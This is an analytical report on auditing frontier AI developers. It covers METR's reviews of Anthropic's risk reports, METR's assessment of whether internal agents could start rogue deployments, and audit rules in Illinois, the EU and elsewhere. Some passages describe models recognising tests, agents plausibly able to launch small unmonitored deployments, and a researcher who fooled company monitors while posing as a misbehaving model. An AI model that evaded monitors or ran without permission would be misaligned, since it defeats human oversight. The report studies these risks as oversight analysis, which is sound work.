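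The argument about misalignment was also difficult to check on paper. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment in a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It bases this on four narrower claims. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and the particular methods used to train these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

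A reviewer would want to know how strong the four reasons are when taken together. They could justify thinking the outcome very unlikely, provided that they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. But if models have learned to recognise tests, the alignment assessment would be too favourable, and some of the experience with earlier models might be too. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

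Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked one section of Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They started before Anthropic announced broader access for embedded evaluators and didn't have that access. In Mowshowitz's summary (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

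Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's feedback, without altering its conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but the right to veto still matters because readers can't see a review that a company has blocked. Reviewers who work only from a report also can't tell what the developer has left out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* found the August report moderately encouraging, assuming Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

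### The early warning threshold, November 2026

METR's fifth review, published on 5 November, shows how much difference access can make. It examined the August report's section on automated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the early warning threshold that Anthropic's safety framework sets for this risk. A company-wide speed-up crosses the threshold if two things are true. Models' capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than extra computing power or some other input.

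In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR had, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

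The public statement left out the estimate's uncertainty, which matters a great deal when the estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. The statement wasn't false, and nobody outside Anthropic could have faulted it from the published text. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then.

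This review was part of a larger project in which METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training with METR's staff and let them interview researchers, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance to. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports several figures, which vary widely.

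| What METR looked at | Speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence together | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised the team | The public can't see some of the evidence, and the team wasn't unanimous |
| The trend in a score that combines many benchmarks | About 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 |
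| Employees' informal votes on how much faster they work | About 12 | People's speed at their own tasks isn't the speed at which the company's models improve |

METR judged, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. The comparison period may also exaggerate the change, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. But METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they had not expected substantial acceleration.

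Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both documents, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

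Anthropic's position has since moved closer to METR's. In its stock market listing documents, published around the same time as the review, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It is unclear whether the review prompted this change, because Anthropic's models had also improved since July. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded from the public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

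### The Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

In all but the last of these reviews, METR mostly responded to what Anthropic had chosen to argue. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR chose the question itself. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether the AI agents they used internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission.

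The assessment covered the models each company was using during a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March 2026. Assessments tied to product launches leave a gap that this avoids, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public details could be disclosed, and then wrote the public report.

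METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity: which harmful actions agents are capable of, whether they might try any, and whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

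Some of the evidence on safeguards came from a test inside Anthropic, described in a progress report by METR (2026). A METR researcher spent weeks there playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors didn't see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors can read their reasoning.

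That inference depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing, an assumption METR had found to be less reliable than Anthropic first reported in 2025. The test also shows what an independent assessment adds, because someone reviewing only Anthropic's written argument would have had to rely on Anthropic's own answer about how well the monitors worked.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits and additions in response to their comments. But the pilot had other restrictions, which METR sets out candidly:

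- Any company could have left without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information.
- The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

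Because of the last point, the Frontier Risk Report is more informative about the industry than about any one developer. Readers learn that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but they can't tell which company's safeguards are weakest or check a particular company's claims about itself. METR's reviews of Anthropic are more useful for checking such claims, even though Anthropic had more control over them.

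### Risk assessments by online platforms

Anthropic invited METR in, but EU law requires very large online platforms to accept similar scrutiny. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires them, along with the largest search engines, to assess the systemic risks their services create, including those from their algorithms. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. Platforms must keep supporting documents for at least three years, so an auditor should have records to inspect.

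Under Article 37, the platforms also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors decide whether a platform has complied with each of its obligations, including the risk assessment, and give an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. If they can't reach an opinion on something, they have to explain why. A platform that gets anything other than a positive opinion has one month to set out how it will follow the auditors' recommendations, or to justify not following them.

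The overall opinion is a poor guide to the quality of a risk assessment. Under the European Commission's rules for these audits, one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform has 50 obligations and an independent 95% chance of satisfying the auditors on each, it has only about an 8% chance of satisfying them on all 50. About 92% of such platforms would get a negative opinion, and most of those would have acceptable risk assessments. A count of negative opinions could make the assessments look far worse than they are. To judge the risk assessment, readers have to find the auditors' conclusion on Article 34 itself.

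Even that conclusion concerns whether the platform assessed its risks diligently, not whether the risks are low. A platform that carefully documents serious harm to teenagers could comply with Article 34, although it would have other duties to reduce that harm. Diligence is also hard to measure. Auditors base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks, so a platform might define a diligent assessment as one with an expert workshop, a list of risks and a manager's signature. The auditors could confirm all three without checking whether the list included the most important risk.

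The Digital Services Act handles confidential evidence better than METR's agreements with Anthropic did. A platform may remove confidential information from the published version of its audit report, but it must send the complete version to the regulators and explain the removals. In November 2026, people outside Anthropic and METR could not rely on a regulator having read the complete version, so they had to trust METR's account of evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

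### Are safety claims precise enough to audit?

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" developers' claims about catastrophic risk. The companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on the existing tests may only mean that training has taught the model to pass them.

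Cotra would rather have third parties produce new evidence than check each step of a company's argument. They would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them, and would publish as much of the evidence as possible so that readers could form their own views. She gives three reasons for publishing. Competitors mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately is difficult both socially and legally. Outside scientists could contribute, and they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast. The public could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, which is very hard when it sees only a verdict.

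Her third reason applies to the November assessment, which came out six weeks later. METR's conclusions may well be right, but readers cannot check most of the important evidence.

Developers could instead make their claims more precise. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed that developers write safety claims that outsiders can verify or falsify. METR had asked for something similar in its first review. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and METR suggested stating how long a task would have to be. It also wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what result would change the conclusion.

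A testable version might be that monitors catch at least 95% of attempts at hidden sabotage on tasks that take a skilled person more than an hour. Auditors could plant such attempts and count how many the monitors miss. They would still have to decide whether the planted attempts resembled what a real model would do, but they and the developer would at least agree on which claim was being tested.

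METR's reviews suggest that Cotra's objection is right about the conclusions of risk reports but too pessimistic about much of what goes into them. Nobody can verify that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low", and METR only agreed or disagreed with such statements. But it could establish that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and it could compare a public sentence with the private estimate behind it. Its questions also led the company to correct what it had said about training pressure. These checks required access to records and someone willing to ask a second time, but not a mature science of AI risk.

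The factor of two is about as precise as claims in these reports get. METR could challenge it only because Anthropic had committed itself to a number rather than to "significant" acceleration, which would have left little to argue about. Even so, the number didn't settle the matter, since reasonable ways of measuring the speed-up gave results both above and below two.

Precision could also encourage developers to make the claims that are easiest to prove. A company could prove that every employee had completed a safety course and say nothing about whether its monitors work. Auditors who only verify a developer's written claims couldn't object to the omission. Somebody also has to ask which claims are missing, which is easier for a team that has tried to assess the risk itself.

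## What audits and certificates do laws, pledges and standards now call for?

Anthropic chose to let METR review its risk reports, and few rules would have required it to. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an annual audit, starting in 2028. Six companies have pledged to the White House that they will hire auditors sooner, with no penalty for breaking the pledge. The EU expects outsiders to test the most capable models, but lets the makers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems. Companies can also get a certificate under an international standard, which covers how they manage AI and gives little information about how any particular model behaves.

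### Illinois: who has to be audited, and from when

The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first comes under the rule if that is later. These dates come from the Act's text, as summaries of the law differ on when its duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also puts the start of the audits in 2028. The Act requires companies to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after the duty begins.

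The audit rule applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act applies this revenue threshold to the company, although the Daily Herald described it as applying to the models. A small laboratory owned by a large corporation could therefore need an audit when a start-up with a more powerful model but little revenue would not.

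The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives worse advice to women would fall outside this definition, so an Illinois audit need not cover bias testing.

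### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model may be dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover security, incidents and the company's use of outside assessors. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. The developer must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

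The auditor checks compliance only with the section of the Act that contains these duties. Rules on reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and registering with the state are in other sections. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a developer that had failed to tell the state about a serious incident, unless the developer had also promised in its framework to report such incidents.

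Most of the audit criteria come from the developer's own framework. The Act lists the subjects that a framework must address but doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a maximum acceptable risk. Suppose one company promises in its framework that a red team with at least two biologists will spend 500 hours on every new model, and another promises "appropriate adversarial testing". Auditors can check the first promise against staff records and test logs. They have almost nothing to check in the second, so the company that made it is less likely to fail.

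The same section may take auditors further, because it also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. To check compliance, auditors would have to compare what the company published with what it knew, as METR did with Anthropic's public sentence about its research speed-up and the private estimate. METR needed Anthropic's permission for that comparison, but an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act.

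As a condition of this access, the developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and may restrict them from taking notes or copies. These limits make sense for a file on nerve agents. But an auditor who can't keep notes would struggle to show how they reached a conclusion, and a regulator would struggle to check it.

The audit report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement
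- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority
- the auditors' methods and the kinds of information they reviewed
- the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The second item comes closest to an audit of internal assurance. A developer might follow its framework all year because one conscientious manager reminds everybody, and an assessment of its controls could reveal that it has no process to replace her reminders if she left.

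The Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist in accounting but, as Krywko reported, not yet in frontier AI. The Act also doesn't specify whether auditors must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so two auditors could both report substantial compliance after doing very different amounts of work. Readers would have to compare the auditors' descriptions of their methods to see the difference.

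### What Illinois publishes and punishes

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the state's Attorney General. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

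State officials can ask for the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too. The Act is weaker here than the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives regulators the complete audit report. Another part of the Illinois law exempts any unredacted copies that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The developer must keep the full report while a model is in use and for five years afterward.

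A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. A critical audit report carries no penalty in itself, and the Act doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. But a finding that the company broke its framework would still give the Attorney General a starting point for a case.

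These are small sums for the companies covered. A first penalty could reach about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them, with revenue just over $500 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, in which outsiders repeat some of the developer's tests, costs $1 million or more. A developer that cared only about money might therefore save nothing by complying in the first year. Public embarrassment and the higher penalty for a second violation would probably be stronger reasons to comply.

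The Act also lets Illinois designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead, provided it requires independent audits and has equivalent or stricter rules on reporting incidents. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would violate the Illinois Act.

### California and New York

Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only the Illinois law requires audits. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that together they amount to a national standard, because developers will operate the same models everywhere. That is fair for most of the paperwork but misleading about audits.

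California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and their release reports must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and fines go up to $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

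New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. Like Illinois's law, it gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not require them to hire an auditor.

An Illinois audit could still be useful in the other two states. A developer will probably publish one framework for the whole country, and California also penalises companies that violate their own frameworks. If an auditor in Illinois reports that a company released a model without the tests it had promised, California officials can read the report online.

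### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The White House's December announcement lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.

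*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord with four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. First, internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

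This design is closer to an audit of internal assurance than most of the laws are. The outsider assesses the developer's controls, whereas a conventional evaluation would only test the model. The outsider also has someone to report to other than the managers whose work is under review.

But Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may act as auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". One might hire a firm to read its policies for two weeks, while the other might let auditors sample a year of test logs. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty, because an evaluator could test a model thoroughly without opening the company's records. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from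 stricter qualifications, but her description of these omissions is accurate.

In December the companies agreed to a timetable. The White House said they would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This differs slightly from the auditor's job in the accord, since an auditor can monitor a model's safety without assessing the company's controls.

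| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Settle the minimum standards that these controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee, which will check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

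The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. This could work well if the auditors start by criticising the draft standards, but it could also mean that a company agrees the scope and fee of an audit before anyone knows what the audit is supposed to test. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the commitment on the board committee is only to "aim" for a meeting.

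The four layers don't provide for publication either. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, so the public may learn only that an auditor exists. The accord carries no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. Under the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. As it stands, the accord couldn't substitute for the Illinois audit, because none of its four layers deals with reporting incidents to a government.

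### The EU: outside tests for the largest models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, counts by default as posing systemic risk. Its provider must red-team and otherwise evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Act itself lets the provider do all the testing.

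The requirement for outsiders comes from a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or choose another way and justify it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that year. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for systemic risks in addition to the provider's own tests. The provider doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

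After the release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions, again unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The access must include versions with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. This is better access than many outside testers have had, but it doesn't include the company's records of its own tests. The code does ask for someone inside the company to assure the board that its risk processes are adequate, but it calls for external assurance only "as appropriate", so an external audit is optional.

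The results go mainly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A provider sends the office a report on each model, with any available reports by external evaluators or an explanation of why it used none. The provider has to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois, although the EU's duty to let outsiders check internal work is weaker.

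### The EU: self-assessment for hiring tools

The AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk, along with many systems used in education, credit scoring and policing. Before selling such a system, the provider must manage its risks, examine the training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and run a quality management system. Someone must then confirm that the provider has met these requirements.

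For a hiring tool, the provider checks its own quality system and documentation against the EU AI Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This is a first-party check under the ISO/IEC definitions, although customers may mistake the mark for official approval. A tool that needs a yearly outside audit under New York City's Local Law 144 could go on sale in Paris without any outsider having recalculated its selection or scoring rates.

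The Act requires assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, in two main situations. The first is when the provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, has not fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. The second is when AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices. In that case, the notified body for the product checks the AI as well.

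After a self-assessed product goes on sale, national authorities can demand its documentation and, in some cases, its source code. They can order the provider to fix or withdraw the system, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules also go up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. The threat of inspection may make the provider prepare its documentation more carefully, but by the time a complaint leads to an inspection, some applicants will already have lost their chance at a job.

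Public bodies and some private firms must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use certain high-risk systems. They send the results to the national authority, but no independent reviewer has to check them. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools and similar systems.

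### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, set objectives, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, including procedures for testing systems and managing data. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out.

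Certification normally takes two steps. Auditors first read the documents to see whether the management system is ready, then interview staff and examine records to see whether the organisation follows it. They return for a shorter visit each year and repeat the full audit every three years. If they find a serious failure, the organisation has to correct it or risk losing the certificate. Customers usually see the certificate and its scope, but not the detailed audit report.

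Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft also hold certificates, as does Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications. A certificate's scope can be narrow. Amazon's first, from November 2024, named four of its cloud services, so customers of its other services could not rely on it.

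Suppose the bank from the earlier example asks its chatbot supplier for proof of safety, and the supplier sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The bank can infer that the supplier has a documented way of testing its systems and that auditors saw evidence of its use, but not that the red team was any good. The standard doesn't set a number of attacks, a skill level for testers or a maximum rate of harmful answers. If the supplier's own policy tolerates harmful answers to 2% of test prompts, the auditors would look for evidence that the supplier follows that policy, and the 2% wouldn't appear on the certificate.

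The same is true of bias. The standard lists fairness among the objectives an organisation may pursue but has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. A vendor could discover that its tool passes far fewer older applicants, record this as a risk, assign someone to work on it and keep its certificate. Workday got its certificate while defending a lawsuit in California over alleged age discrimination by its screening tools. The certificate is not evidence for either side, because the certifier did not base it on how the tools treat older people.

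The certificate is still reasonable evidence that a company has internal assurance, though not that the assurance works. A company with no list of its AI systems and nobody responsible for testing them would have trouble getting certified, and such a company probably tests badly.

### The related standards

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to carry out an impact assessment: when to start one, whom to consider, what to record and when to revise it. Following it would help the developer of a child-protection tool to consider families as well as caseworkers. Because the standard contains guidance rather than requirements, organisations cannot be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess impacts, but they do not have to use the method in ISO/IEC 42005.

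ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The additions include what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. A national accreditation body can use them to assess the certifiers that audit companies. Anthropic's first certificate predates the standard. The standard should reduce the risk that someone who knows only office procedures certifies an AI developer, but the certificate still covers only a management system.

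Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with technical testing of the agents and new tests every quarter. Quarterly tests would partly solve the problem that audit findings go out of date when a system changes. Customers would still learn more about the agents than about the quality of the developer's own tests.

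### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

The British government has focused on assurance providers, the people who do the checking. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which puts no new duties on developers. The roadmap identifies three problems that would weaken any audit law: customers can't easily judge providers' quality, too few people have the right mix of skills, and providers often can't get the information they need from developers.

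The department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms. It preferred to start with the professionals, because technical standards for the methods were not yet mature enough to certify against. It planned to bring together professional bodies and other organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, then set out the skills auditors need and the information they should have access to. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques.

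Illinois has taken these steps in the opposite order. It will require audits from 2028, on the assumption that competent auditors and accepted standards will exist by then. The British approach avoids forcing companies to buy poor audits, but without a legal duty there may be too little demand to pay for auditors' training, and developers can keep refusing access.

### How the instruments compare

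| Instrument | Who it covers | Internal work required | What an outsider checks | What becomes public | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk assessments, internal controls | Compliance with the framework section of the Act; internal controls | Summary and redacted audit report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; no duty to follow recommendations |
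| California SB 53 | Same thresholds | Safety framework and risk assessments | Nothing compulsory | Framework; extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and risk assessments | Nothing compulsory | Framework and release reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Controls, internal safety team, board committee | Whether the controls work; method undefined | No publication of audit reports provided for | No penalty |
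| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk; outside tests for those that follow the code | Evaluation, red teaming, risk reduction | The model's risks, with two exceptions | Summary where necessary; fuller report to the AI Office | Under the Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of hiring tools, credit scoring and others | Risk management, bias checks on data, documentation | Usually nothing before sale; notified bodies check some biometric systems and regulated products | Declaration of conformity, CE mark and, for most listed uses, an entry in an EU database | Correction or withdrawal; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
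| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that applies | AI management system, including impact assessment | Whether the management system meets the standard | Usually the certificate and its scope | Correction, or loss of the certificate |
| UK assurance roadmap | Assurance professionals, voluntarily | None for developers | Nothing yet | Planned code of ethics and skills framework | No penalty |

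## Can an auditor be independent of the developer it audits?

The Illinois law bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars any fee that depends on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

### Where dependence comes from

A developer can influence an audit by choosing the auditor, paying the fee, setting the scope, deciding which records and staff the auditor sees, or editing or blocking the report. The auditor's staff may also have friends at the company or hope to work there.

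An audit arrangement can fix one of these problems and leave the rest. pymetrics paid its auditors in full before seeing their findings, so it couldn't withhold money over a bad result, but it drew the sample of projects they examined. OpenAI limited the scope of METR's review of the gpt-oss tests, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish it.

A developer's control over the scope of an audit is easy to overlook because the report doesn't show it. A developer with poor monitoring of its AI agents could invite a respected auditor to check only its biology tests, and let the auditor publish the full report. The auditor would report honestly, but readers would learn nothing about the monitoring. Desai adds the case of a firm that assesses controls it helped the developer design.

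It is hard to tell from a single audit whether any of this changed the result, because a lenient report on a careful company reads much like an honest one. The best evidence comes from a field where researchers could measure the true result themselves.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution control board. Under the usual system, each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid the auditor directly. Auditors visited during the year, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and compared them with the legal limits.

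Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The control group went on hiring auditors as before. For the treatment group, the researchers changed several things at once:

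- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory couldn't shop around.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and the auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these back-checks showed them to be.

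The researchers measured pollution at control factories too, so they could compare auditors' reports under each system with actual emissions. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully for the factories they had been assigned than for those that had hired them. That makes it unlikely that the old system had simply attracted dishonest or incompetent people.

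Emissions from factories in the treatment group also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the control group, mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment as part of its audit scheme.

The experiment is strong evidence that who hires and pays an auditor can change what the auditor reports. The treatment factories got all the changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have removed auditors' reason to lie without giving them a reason to work hard.

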